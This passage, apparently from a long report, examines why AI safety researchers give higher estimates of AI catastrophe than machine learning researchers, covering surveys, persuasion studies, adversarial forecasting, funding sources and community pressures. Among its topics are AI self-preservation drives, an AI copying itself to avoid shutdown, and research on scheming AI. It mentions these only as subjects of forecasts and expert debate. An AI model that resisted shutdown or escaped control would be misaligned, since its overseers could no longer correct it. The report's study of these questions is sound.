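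In Lohn's scheme, doubting an expert reduces the weight of her alarming and reassuring beliefs by the same proportion. Suppose she is 20% certain of catastrophe and 80% certain of safety, and an analyst considers her only 30% reliable. Her view shrinks to 6% for catastrophe and 24% for safety, and the other 70% becomes ignorance. Deciding that neither group is reliable is therefore no reason to conclude that the risk is small.

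If experts are as sensitive to question format as the graduates were, the surveys may not be able to separate even 10% from 0.01%. The 2020 poll of safety researchers is a partial test of this. Its answer options went well below 0.01%, yet the median respondent still chose 10%. The AI Impacts surveys, which asked machine learning researchers for percentages, have no comparable result. Asking half of these researchers for the odds of extinction as one in some number, with the lightning strike as an example, would show whether their 5% is a belief or a product of the percentage format.

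## Does studying the arguments raise people's estimates?

If a machine learning researcher says 5% only because a survey asked her for a number, studying the arguments ought to change her estimate. If safety researchers' estimates reflect evidence, hers should rise as she reads, even if she came to the subject by accident and has no plans to work on it. In the sorting model, nobody learns anything from the arguments, so a person who studied them without having chosen to would, on average, keep the same estimate.

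Few datasets can show whether studying the arguments raises people's estimates, because the participants must be people who didn't take up the subject out of existing worry and whose estimates were recorded before they studied it. To close the whole gap between 5% and 25%, studying would have to multiply a person's odds by 6.3, a rise of 1.85 in log-odds. A third of that rise in log-odds would take a person from 5% to about 9%.

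### Who knows the arguments and who worries

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field asked his 111 respondents how well they knew four AI safety ideas. One was instrumental convergence, the tendency of intelligent agents to pursue certain subgoals, such as self-preservation, whatever their final aims. Only 21% knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had heard only the name. (Field's abstract mistakenly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it at all.) A third knew equally little about the alignment problem, the difficulty of getting AI systems to pursue human values and interests.

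The people who knew least about these ideas also tended to worry least. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the opinion that people overstate the catastrophic risks. Of the respondents who knew about scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that humans can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research, rather than from rejecting its premises.

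A correlation of −0.23 accounts for only about 5% of the variation in opinion, and much of the correlation may come from the safety researchers, who made up about 9% of the sample. They were far more worried than everyone else and more familiar with the vocabulary. If they averaged 3.5 on Field's familiarity scale of 0 to 4, they would produce a correlation of about −0.2 by themselves, even if familiarity made no difference to anyone else's opinion.

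People can also accept the idea of instrumental convergence without knowing the term. Of the respondents, 51% agreed that drives towards self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI. Academics and safety researchers gave similar answers to that statement but disagreed strongly about whether people overstate the risks. Most of their disagreement must therefore be about something other than instrumental convergence, such as whether humans would notice and correct those drives in time.

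Grace and colleagues asked machine learning authors how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. On the extinction questions, the median estimate was 9% among those who had thought about them "a lot" or "a great deal" and 5% among those who had thought about them little. The odds differ by a factor of 1.9, so 9% is about a third of the way from 5% to 25% on the log-odds scale. On the question about long-run effects, however, the median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in both groups.

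One table in the paper wrongly shows a much larger difference on that last question. In the table, 71% of those who had thought a lot and 34% of those who had thought little gave more than a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. Those shares come to about 1,000 people, nearly everyone in the survey who gave 10% or more. That would leave at most a few dozen such people among the roughly 970 others who answered. The group that had thought a lot also had a median of 5%, so 71% of its members can't have been above 10%.

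General experience with AI doesn't seem to raise estimates. An extremely bad outcome got at least a 5% chance from 57.8% of all respondents, compared with 51.4% of those with ten or more years in their field and 48% of those with twenty or more. The more experienced respondents are also from an older generation, so the difference may have little to do with what they learned on the job. Still, decades of building AI systems evidently don't lead most people to estimates like the safety leaders'.

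Both evidence and self-selection can explain why people who have thought more about the risk are more worried. Thinking about it may have raised their estimates, or they may have thought about it because they were already worried, as Grace and colleagues point out. Self-selection can also affect who keeps reading about the risk, not just who makes a career of it. A researcher who spends an afternoon on the subject, finds it silly and drops it will later say she has thought about it "a little". One who finds it alarming will keep reading and end up among those who have thought about it more.

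### Short readings and long conversations

Field also ran a small experiment in which his respondents rated the nine statements about AI, read a short text and rated the statements again. A computer chose each respondent's text at random from four: an excerpt by Stuart Russell on alignment, Bill Joy's essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, a dramatic near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, and a *WIRED* article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Random assignment prevented worried people from choosing an alarming text.

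Respondents became slightly more concerned, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance, and the texts had similar effects. Field takes this as a sign that people hold stable worldviews and may become defensive when challenged. But the reading took less than five minutes, and only 87 people reached the final part of the survey, about 22 for each text. If individual changes typically varied by 0.8 points, the experiment could reliably detect a difference between two texts only if it was at least about 0.7 points. The result makes sudden conversions unlikely, but the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

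In February and March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers one at a time, 92 of them chosen from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML. Gates presented the arguments that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that such systems will have an incentive to avoid being shut off. Shermohammed and Gates (2023) report in *Quantitative analysis of interviews with 97 AI researchers* that the interviewees were split on both arguments. Those who disagreed often said that developers would solve such problems in the normal course of their work or catch them in testing before release.

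Five to six months after the interviews, Gates emailed the researchers to ask whether the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs. According to *Predicting research interest in AI alignment*, 82 of the 86 people contacted replied; 51% said yes, and 15% said the interview had led them to do something new at work. During the interviews, 24 of the 58 people whom Gates asked (41%) said they had changed their minds about something. Gates tended not to ask people who seemed unlikely to have changed their minds. If none of the 39 people who weren't asked had done so, the share would fall to 25%.

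The interviewees were mostly machine learning researchers who had not chosen to work on safety, so the results count against a strict version of the self-selection view, in which exposure to the arguments changes nothing. But *Predicting research interest in AI alignment* shows that the follow-up was a yes-or-no question that didn't record the direction of any change, so someone who came away thinking the arguments were weaker than she had feared could also answer yes. Some people may also have said yes to be polite, since they were replying to the person who had interviewed them. Nobody recorded a probability of catastrophe before or after, so the interviews can't show how far anyone's estimate moved.

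Some hints suggest that the changes were mostly towards taking the risk more seriously. Of the 30 people who said at some point that AGI would never happen, nine later gave an estimate of when it might. In Gates's experience, people who hadn't thought about AGI before were more likely to revise their estimates. The follow-up analysis also found that people who had already heard of AI safety were somewhat more sympathetic to the arguments, and that newcomers were perhaps more likely to report a lasting effect. Learning would explain both patterns, because the first encounter with an argument should change people's views the most. Selection explains why people who had heard of the field were more sympathetic, but not why newcomers would change more, though the evidence that they did is weak.

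None of the people who reported doing something new at work had expressed interest in alignment research during the interview. If such people become more worried but stay in machine learning, they raise the average estimate among machine learning researchers and narrow the gap with safety researchers. A survey of safety researchers would not capture this change.

Gates suggests in *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* that established researchers have more detailed worldviews than younger people, so changing their minds takes much more dialogue. That could be why Gates's conversations seem to have had more effect than Field's readings, although nobody has compared the two methods on the same people.

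### Months of debate between forecasters

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave people much more time. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and experts to debate long-term threats, including AI, nuclear war and pandemics. According to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, participants had incentives both to forecast accurately and to write persuasive arguments. The superforecasters are especially relevant here because they qualified through their forecasts on other topics.

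These superforecasters gave a median estimate of 0.38% for extinction by AI, compared with 3% for the AI experts. Grace and colleagues also report medians of 2% for experts on nuclear and biological risks and 4.75% for 15 specialists in existential risk in general. The specialists' odds were 13 times those of the superforecasters, but with so few specialists their median is uncertain, with a confidence interval of 1.9% to 14%.

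Superforecasters and experts didn't converge, despite months of debate and millions of words. The people most and least worried about AI agreed surprisingly well on 45 shorter-run indicators, so the dispute didn't seem to be about the near future. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's near-term questions had resolved, and superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate on them overall.

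The tournament's results count against the idea that hearing the case for danger is enough to persuade an intelligent outsider. But participants had many threats to consider, and some may have spent little time on AI. The institute therefore ran a second project on AI alone.

### Eight weeks with the other side

An adversarial collaboration is a study in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes one from April and May 2023. Eleven participants were experts who were worried about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, and others in the effective altruism community had recommended them. The other 11 participants, nine superforecasters and two experts, were sceptics.

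For eight weeks, the participants read background material, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. Their main forecast was the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant human extinction, or a collapse that kept either the world's population below 1 million or its annual output below $1 trillion for at least a million years. A future in which people lived comfortably under the permanent control of machines would not count.

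| Median answer | Concerned group | Sceptical group |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent on the project | 31 | 80 |
| Existential catastrophe due to AI by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| The same, at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| AI better than humans in over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |
| Year in which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |

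The gap between the groups shrank by a fifth in percentage points, mostly because the concerned group lowered its estimates. It shrank by only 8% on the log-odds scale. The concerned group's odds were about 330 times the sceptics' at the start and about 210 times at the end.

Even this overstates the effect of the arguments. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to politicians and the public paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Some convergence was likely anyway, because the institute picked people with extreme views. Someone who gives an unusually high or low estimate will often give a less extreme one two months later, even if nobody has argued with them.

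The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project, and each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so laziness and misunderstanding don't explain the result. Many sceptics also took the danger seriously. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

The two groups' forecasts for the distant future were much closer. As the table shows, both thought AI would probably overtake people at most mental work this century. Both also saw a large chance of severe harm over the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population or very low human well-being. The concerned group's odds of such harm were only about 1.6 times the sceptics'. But the concerned group expected most of the danger before 2100, while the sceptics spread it over the whole millennium.

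Participants also looked for cruxes, meaning questions that would resolve by 2030 and change people's estimates as much as possible. Suppose someone at 25% thinks there is a 20% chance of a breakthrough in making AI safe. Her estimate will fall to 6.2% if it happens and rise to 29.7% if it doesn't. The average of these, weighted by their probabilities, is the 25% she started with. A useful crux will change her estimate a lot, but she can't know in advance in which direction.

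One of the best cruxes was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The institute expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 points to about 21.5, a reduction of about 5%. Economic growth and progress in many AI capabilities were weak cruxes, though people often bring them up in these debates.

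The concerned group's best cruxes were mostly about alignment and alignment research, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems that visibly sought power. Resolving one group's cruxes would therefore often do little to change the other's views. This is one reason both sides can learn a lot from a debate and still disagree widely.

### Why so few people moved

One explanation is that the arguments are weak. Evidence should multiply anyone's odds by the same factor, so the sceptics' low starting point doesn't explain why they moved so little. If the case for danger had a likelihood ratio of 6.3, a sceptic hearing it for the first time should have gone from 0.10% to 0.63%. The sceptics' median rose only to 0.12%, a factor of 1.2. Sceptics who had heard the case before had less reason to move, but their starting estimate of 0.10% already took it into account.

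However, the sceptics' arguments also had little effect on the concerned group, whose odds fell by a quarter, partly because of the news. If a failure to persuade showed that the case for danger was weak, it would show much the same about the case against danger.

A better explanation is that the groups disagreed about what counts as evidence. The sceptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, which makes rapid extinction unlikely. The concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. They were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics, like Sempere, doubted that such arguments are much use for predicting the future. Someone who gives every such argument a likelihood ratio close to 1 can study many of them carefully and barely change their estimate.

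This would also explain why the sceptics said real demonstrations of dangerous AI would change their minds. Hinton and Bengio raised their estimates after seeing what language models could do, although the theoretical arguments had been available for years. If many people learn about AI risk this way, a debate held in spring 2023 tested only part of what might persuade them. It would be informative to ask the participants for their estimates again, because AI has changed so much since then.

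Eight weeks may also have been too short, or the sceptics may have been the wrong people to ask. The institute chose them because they disagreed strongly with the concerned group, so it had left out anyone whom the arguments had already persuaded. The study is therefore a good way to learn why firm opponents disagree, but a poor way to estimate how a typical newcomer would respond. Most of Gates's interviewees had no such settled position, and about half of them reported a lasting effect. The journal version of the institute's study is *Belief updating in AI-risk debates: Exploring the limits of adversarial collaboration* (Rosenberg, 2025).

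The institute also found that both groups would learn a lot from whether their own peers had changed their minds by 2030. It thinks the more likely reason is that a trusted colleague's change of mind would indicate surprising new information, but some participants may simply follow their peers. If so, they could keep their estimates through 80 hours of argument and then change them quickly once their peers did.

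In these results, able and diligent people understood the arguments and stayed near 0.1%, so understanding them probably doesn't bring everyone near 25%. Learning the arguments may still plausibly have a smaller effect on people new to the subject. The difference between 9% and 5% in the survey of machine learning authors is a rough estimate of that effect. If all of the difference came from learning, thinking about the subject would multiply the odds by 1.9, and selection or other evidence would have to multiply them by a further 3.4 to reach 25%. The true effect is probably smaller, as some of those people thought about the subject because they were already worried. On the other hand, safety researchers study it for far longer than most machine learning authors who say they have thought about it "a lot".

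### A study that could separate learning from selection

A better study would begin before people had heard the arguments. Researchers could recruit first-year graduate students in machine learning, ask for their estimates as percentages and as odds, and randomly assign them to three groups. The first would take a term-long seminar on the case for and against AI catastrophe. The second would take an equally long seminar on another topic, such as bias in AI systems. The third would take the same seminar as the second group and also be told the safety leaders' median estimate of 25%, but not the reasons for it.

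The difference between the first two groups would measure learning from arguments, and the difference between the last two would measure deference. The study would need a comparison group because news also changes people's estimates, as it did in 2023. If opinions were as spread out as in the sorting model, 250 students in each group would be enough to give the researchers about a four-in-five chance of detecting a shift of 0.5 in log-odds, such as from 5% to 8%.

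The researchers would then follow everyone for at least five years, including students who dropped out or left AI. Suppose the whole class started with a median estimate of 5%, while the students who later went into safety started at 15% and had reached 20% five years later. Suppose also that those still in the field by then had a median of 25%. The total rise from 5% to 25% is 1.85 in log-odds, of which 1.21 would come from who entered the field, 0.35 from people changing their minds after the study began, and 0.29 from who left. Current surveys record only the first and last figures, the 5% and the 25%.

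A rise in the first group's estimates would show that the seminar was persuasive, but not that its conclusions were true. To separate the two, the researchers could have someone who accepts the arguments teach half of the seminars and a sceptic teach the rest, using the same reading list. If each teacher's students moved equally far towards that teacher's view, the changes would mostly reflect the teachers' opinions. If students of both teachers became more worried, that would be much better evidence that the arguments had merit.

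A large, consistent rise would also be useful to people who had never taken the seminar. If someone knew that careful study raised the estimates of people like her from 5% to 25%, and trusted that the evidence caused the rise, she should raise her own estimate before studying the arguments herself. As the example of the crux shows, her present estimate should already be the average of the estimates she expects to hold later.

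Safety training programmes with more applicants than places could already test whether joining the field changes people's estimates. They could ask every applicant for an estimate, then a few years later survey those they had narrowly accepted and those they had narrowly rejected. The comparison couldn't measure self-selection into the field, because everyone in it would have chosen to apply.

The Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly surveys the same panel of AI experts, which supplied the 2026 forecasts for slow and rapid progress. These surveys can show how the panel's members respond to new AI systems and to each other. But the members were already experts when they joined, so the surveys can't show what they believed before they first heard the arguments.

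## Do funding, careers and community norms push estimates up?

A safety researcher's salary, friendships and reputation may all depend partly on what she says about the risk. These incentives could influence her estimate for years without her noticing, even if she hears no new argument.

### Who pays for AI safety

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, gives more money to AI safety than all the other large donors combined. Most of its money comes from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), Coefficient gave $409 million in 2025, about 72% of the $566 million from all the donors listed. The forecast for 2026 is $1 billion out of roughly $1.85 billion, or 54%. Many of these figures are best guesses, and some money is counted twice because donors also give to each other.

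Funding has grown very fast. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the foundation committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. In August 2026 alone, it committed $352 million.

The field depends on Moskovitz more than Coefficient's falling share suggests. He also supplied $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round, and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn supplied the rest. Few people decide where the money goes. In the recruitment post *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a Coefficient employee estimates that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. A typical grant needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it.

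AI companies are becoming a second source of AI safety funding. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, gave nothing to AI safety in 2025, but Manifund expects it to give about $250 million in 2026. Part of that will go to related work such as biosecurity, and the foundation has not published a list of grants. Even more could come from Anthropic, whose seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Fortune (2026) reported in January that they had about $3.7 billion each, so the pledges total about $21 billion, though the co-founders have not promised it all to AI safety.

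Governments contribute much less than Coefficient does. Britain's AI Security Institute runs a pooled fund of more than £27 million for alignment research, and some of that comes from Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, says that government institutes have struggled to keep their staff (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*).

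All these figures leave out the salaries that AI companies pay their own safety researchers. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes safety work moving out of universities and into companies and non-profits, so companies may pay for a large part of the field. (Transformer's own main funder is Coefficient.)

### How money could raise the estimates

Funders may pick people who already agree with them, and grantees may adjust what they say to please funders. The whole field's funding may also depend on the danger looking large.

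There is good evidence that funders choose people who take the risk seriously, since they do so openly. Coefficient usually finds grantees through its own research, and its call for founders of new safety organisations automatically filters out proposals unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI. These funding choices are another selection effect, because they change who can afford to work in the field.

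But a funder can take the risk seriously without wanting high estimates. Berger told Smith that Coefficient became interested in AI because it saw "a low probability, but a really big outcome". Someone who thinks this way would be willing to fund a researcher who puts the risk at 1%. In the sorting model, a 1% threshold for entry raises the field's median estimate only from 5% to about 8%.

Coefficient has also funded people whose results challenged its views. In December 2022, it recommended $6.3 million for the Forecasting Research Institute, two months after the institute's tournament in which superforecasters gave AI extinction a median probability of 0.38%.

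It is much harder to find out whether grantees adjust their estimates, because anyone who did would have good reason to keep quiet. The known examples mostly concern what researchers study, not the estimates they give. Transformer reports that Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, blamed the boom in mechanistic interpretability research on the feelings of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, two academics in a neighbouring field, joked about why their colleagues had taken it up: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza."

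If funding can change what people study, it might also change what they say about the risk, though not necessarily by raising their estimates. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's organisers don't want to recommend work that would foreseeably inflame public debate about AI. In October 2026 the fund withdrew a recommended grant because of the recipient's public statements. This gives applicants some reason to sound calm.

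### The dispute over AI Impacts' funding

The best-known complaint about funding concerns AI Impacts' survey of machine learning authors. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, several researchers worried that AI Impacts had leaned towards alarm, partly because it had received money from Open Philanthropy and other backers of effective altruism. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He thought many of them were written from the perspective of people who expect doom. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, because the survey asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen.

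Katja Grace, the lead researcher at AI Impacts, replied that she had written one of the best pieces on counterarguments to extinction by AI. She said she didn't know what all her colleagues believed about the risk, and that their views were more varied than people think. She also argued that at least one survey should find out whether most AI researchers are worried about extinction.

The critics did not show that any funder had influenced the questions. They were right that wording matters, since the same survey produced medians of 5% and 10% for closely related questions. But the survey measures machine learning authors, who are the less worried group. If its funding or wording raised their answers, they are even less worried than those answers suggest, and the gap between them and safety researchers is larger. Dietterich's refusal has a similar effect because it removed a critic from the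 sample.

### Does the field need a high number?

In a forum debate about the superforecasters' low estimates, one commenter wrote that AI safety workers have a "giant financial and status incentive" to inflate the danger. Another answered that AI safety wouldn't make a list of the top thousand careers for someone who wanted to be rich and famous. The first replied that safety workers' job security and status depended entirely on the risk being high. A third pointed out that the same argument applies to AI developers, who have money and status to gain by playing the risk down.

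A higher risk estimate could help the field raise money because it lowers the estimated cost of saving a life. Suppose the $1.85 billion expected for 2026 removes one-thousandth of the risk to the 8 billion people alive today. If the risk is 1%, the money saves 80,000 lives in expectation, at about $23,000 each. If the risk is 25%, it saves 2 million, at about $900 each. Coefficient also funds global health, so its staff could reasonably care about that difference in cost. Donors who also count future generations would care less, because the cost per life would look very low to them even at 1%.

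This gives the field a motive to give high estimates, but there is little sign that it has raised them. Safety researchers already gave medians of 10% to 30% in 2020 and 2021, when the field was much smaller. The safety leaders' median was 25% in 2026, after funding had grown enormously. The surveys asked different questions, so comparing them could miss a modest rise.

### Pay, shares and prizes

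Many safety researchers could earn more by helping to build AI. Transformer notes that the average computer science PhD stipend is about a fifth of the median salary for OpenAI's technical staff. A researcher who decides that the risk is tiny can often take a better-paid job with a clear conscience, so she has a financial reason to lower her estimate.

The pay gap may be shrinking. Coefficient now encourages grantees to ask for larger budgets so they can pay higher salaries, and the training organisation BlueDot Impact offers grants of up to $200,000 to people who switch to AI safety or biosecurity. Applications to MATS, a leading training programme for safety researchers, have risen about twentyfold in three years, and the programme is now nearly as hard to get into as Harvard.

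Now that more people want this work, newcomers have more reason to say what senior people want to hear. Personal connections also matter in hiring. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who recently recruited a team, told Transformer that hiring someone he already knows is much easier than vetting a stranger. Experienced researchers have less to fear from disagreeing. Safety leaders at the 2026 summit broadly agreed that the field was short of talent rather than money.

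Safety staff at AI companies often own shares, which will be worth more if the company grows quickly and no government stops it. This gives them a reason to believe that the danger is manageable. One Anthropic employee wrote that owning shares hardly affected their decisions, but that they had seriously considered committing all the shares to charity so that at least one member of staff would be visibly free of this bias. Coefficient has a similar worry about its own investments in AI companies, so by default it gives the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation to keep its policy funding independent of their value.

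Companies also influence what their staff can publish. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff checked papers for anything unflattering, and that this affected which projects people were willing to start. A former researcher there said claims about how good AI would be faced a "much, much lower bar" than claims about its downsides. Careful papers with worrying results may never be published, even though executives publicly warn about catastrophe, sometimes to their companies' advantage.

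Donations from Anthropic's staff could bring some of these pressures to the non-profits. According to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, the company let current and former staff sell up to $6 billion of shares in early 2026. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose* argues that these donors share friends, information, advisers and a financial interest in Anthropic's success, so they may favour similar organisations even if nobody pressures them. The essay also gives the objection that drug company employees donate to groups critical of their industry all the time. If the argument is right, groups that want to halt AI development would probably lose out. Their staff probably have some of the highest risk estimates, so the new money could lower the field's average.

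Funders have also offered prizes for arguments against their own views. In 2022 the Future Fund, the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, announced prizes of $15,000 to $1.5 million for work that informed its basic assumptions about the future of AI. FTX went bankrupt while the contest was still open. The fund's staff resigned, and an update to *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* says the prizes will very probably never be paid.

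Open Philanthropy then ran a smaller contest, described in Schukraft and Favaloro (2023), *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, which offered $225,000 for new considerations about when advanced AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be. Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, reports that it drew 135 entries. Most of the six winners argued for lower risk or later arrival. One put the chance that AI systems will by default learn to deceive their makers at under 1%, and another argued that financial markets do not expect transformative AI within 30 years. Schukraft adds that the judges did not endorse every argument. The foundation gave a further $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for its tournament, which the foundation called the best recent challenge to its own views on AI.

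A funder that wanted only agreement would not have offered these essay prizes. But $300,000 is less than 0.2% of what the foundation committed to AI safety the following year, and grants can pay believers' salaries for years, which a one-off prize does not do for a sceptic. When one reader complained that the judges all came from Open Philanthropy, an organiser shared the worry about groupthink. The organiser expected most entries to come from people with the same basic worldview, and feared that the judges might miss an excellent point written in an unfamiliar style.

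### Whose opinion people borrow

If many safety researchers defer to the same few people, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Clarke (2022), in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, suspected this was happening with forecasts of when AGI would arrive. He wrote that few people seemed to have worked out their own dates, so everyone might be treating opinions as independent when they came from the same ten or so people.

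That month he helped run a survey of 91 users of two forums popular with effective altruists and AI safety researchers. It asked whom they deferred to most, second most and third most on AGI timelines. The two most common answers were themselves and Ajeya Cotra, each given at least twice as often as any other answer. The next most common were Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky. Cotra and Karnofsky both worked at the time for Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder.

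More respondents than Clarke expected reported relying on their own judgement, though some may have said so because it sounds better. One reader admitted that Cotra's and Kokotajlo's dates had strongly influenced even those views of their own that seemed independent. The respondents volunteered, so they may not represent the forums, let alone the field. The survey also covered timelines rather than p(doom), and the two were only weakly related among the safety leaders.

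Still, borrowing on this scale would make a survey much less informative. Suppose 100 people give estimates that average 25% when averaged in log-odds, with a standard deviation of 2 in log-odds. If they reached their estimates independently, the 95% confidence interval for the average runs from 18% to 33%. If they copied ten people whose estimates had the same average and spread, the interval runs from 9% to 54%. Copying lets a few people's mistakes spread through the whole field, but it doesn't consistently push the average up or down.

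Deference could also encourage exaggeration. The employee of 80,000 Hours whose estimate was near 5% described deferring "at a discount" to people with high estimates, and realised that this could reward them for giving even higher ones. If a researcher wants readers to settle on 20%, and knows they will halve whatever she says, she has a reason to say 40%. Someone replied that this incentive could exist but didn't seem to be having an effect.

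### A community that trains its own experts

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, published in *First Monday*, Shazeda Ahmed and her co-authors argue that community-building and research in AI safety reinforce each other. They studied how the community produces and spreads its ideas through web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research and prize competitions. For example, a student might join a campus group, read Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, get career advice from people who share its concerns, take a job at an AI company and then read safety papers on the forums where the same people meet.

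On this account, even a prize for dissent can strengthen the community, because it brings outsiders' objections into a debate on insiders' terms. The organiser's worry about unfamiliar styles of argument supports that reading. But the study describes a culture and doesn't measure its effect on anyone's risk estimate. Training recruits, giving prizes and holding conferences don't show bias by themselves, since a cancer research institute does the same for people who think cancer is serious. The key question is whether members can say the danger is small and still have a career.

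One adviser at 80,000 Hours, describing a personal approach, wrote that it would be a big mistake to treat the job as charismatic persuasion. The adviser tries to give reasons and a confidence level for each opinion, encourages people to think for themselves and looks for ways to keep them from deferring too much. However, Nuño Sempere, the forecaster who thinks the field has looked too hard for arguments on one side, noticed that moving to the San Francisco Bay Area often raises people's estimates, and took this as a sign of social pressure. In his own circle, he felt pressure to accept outright a well-known argument against breaking AI risk into a chain of steps, when he wanted to give it only some weight.

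The commenter from MIRI who disagreed with Sempere accepted that social pressure distorts some people's views, but thought the wider culture pushes harder in the other direction. He said the idea that machines might kill everyone sounds like science fiction, and that he needed time and like-minded friends before he could weigh it calmly. Both may be right, because a community can help people take a strange idea seriously and then make it awkward to reject.

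Close communities may also read too much into experiments. Transformer quotes researchers who compare studies of scheming AI with the ape-language research of 50 years ago, when scientists who hoped that apes could use language read too much into the animals' behaviour. They warn that a small group of authors who know each other and already expect dangerous AI write most of the papers that report it. This is a reason to have sceptics design some experiments and check the results, though it doesn't show that any particular result is wrong.

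### The summit's guest list and memos

The survey of safety leaders led to an argument about this kind of influence. The critic of the guest list called the survey an echo chamber, arguing that the organisers had recommended memos by prominent members of one like-minded group, polled that group, and then presented the results as what leaders in AI safety think.

The organiser who ran the survey replied that the team had initially recommended some memos but soon began ranking them by attendees' votes, and that some of the original choices did poorly. Many people had probably answered the survey before they read the memos or saw the full agenda, though the organiser did not have complete data on this. Comparing answers given before the memos came out with those given afterwards would help to settle the question.

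The dispute about memos was mainly about priorities. The memos the critic objected to urged more work on preventing humans from using AI to seize power, which most respondents also wanted. They may have influenced that preference, but were much less likely to affect the median estimate of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment. They could have raised it a little if they led respondents to consider that a permanent dictatorship might count as disempowerment. But nobody in the exchange claimed that the memos gave attendees an estimate of how likely a catastrophe was.

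Respondents don't seem to have simply repeated what they had read. Those who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more effort on misaligned AI, while those who expected it later leaned clearly towards less. If the memos influenced everyone in the same way, they can't explain that difference.

The guest list could have affected the risk estimates more than the memos did, but the direction is unclear. Another commenter named five groups outside the cluster the critic had described, including MIRI, campaigners for a pause in AI development and academic machine learning researchers. An attendee thought about two and a half of the five were decently represented. More people from MIRI or the pause campaign would probably have raised the median estimate, while more academics would probably have lowered it.

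### Fear of sounding strange

Some safety researchers have felt pressure to give lower numbers than they believe. In a discussion of Bensinger's 2021 poll, one person said the 2020 poll of safety researchers had made him uneasy because he feared making himself or the community look weird. He gave his true estimates anyway, but felt odd assigning 65% to events he expected respected colleagues to put at only 10%. After two conversations with people he thought would dislike high probabilities, he also noticed that he had unintentionally given unusually low chances of advanced AI arriving soon.

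Bensinger suspected that researchers commonly understate AI risk. He argued that a researcher who calls a risk unlikely but worth attention sounds like a sober scientist, while one who calls it likely sounds like a crackpot prophet. People may also worry about causing a panic or having to defend an unusual opinion to everyone who hears it. He thought similar pressures had led many scientists to understate the danger of COVID in early 2020.

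If fear of looking strange makes people lower their public estimates, they should give higher ones anonymously. Another participant compared Bensinger's anonymous poll with about 15 earlier estimates, most of them from people at the organisations he had surveyed. Bensinger's poll ranked roughly fourth highest, which fits this explanation, but three earlier anonymous surveys, including the 2020 poll, had given clearly lower figures. The participant concluded that fear of looking strange could not easily explain the whole pattern.

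Machine learning researchers have faced stronger pressure of this kind. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Saphra compared their suspicion to how people feel about someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". Money affects this group too. Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* quotes the argument, made in the same *First Monday* issue as Ahmed's study, that a small group of wealthy industrialists seems to limit what can appear in mainstream computer science publications.

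Anonymous surveys should remove some of this pressure, but a researcher who has spent ten years among people who laugh at the idea may never have considered it seriously. Fear of ridicule probably matters less than it did in 2021, because the field has become more respectable. Saphra now calls safety research a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments.

### Which way the pressures push

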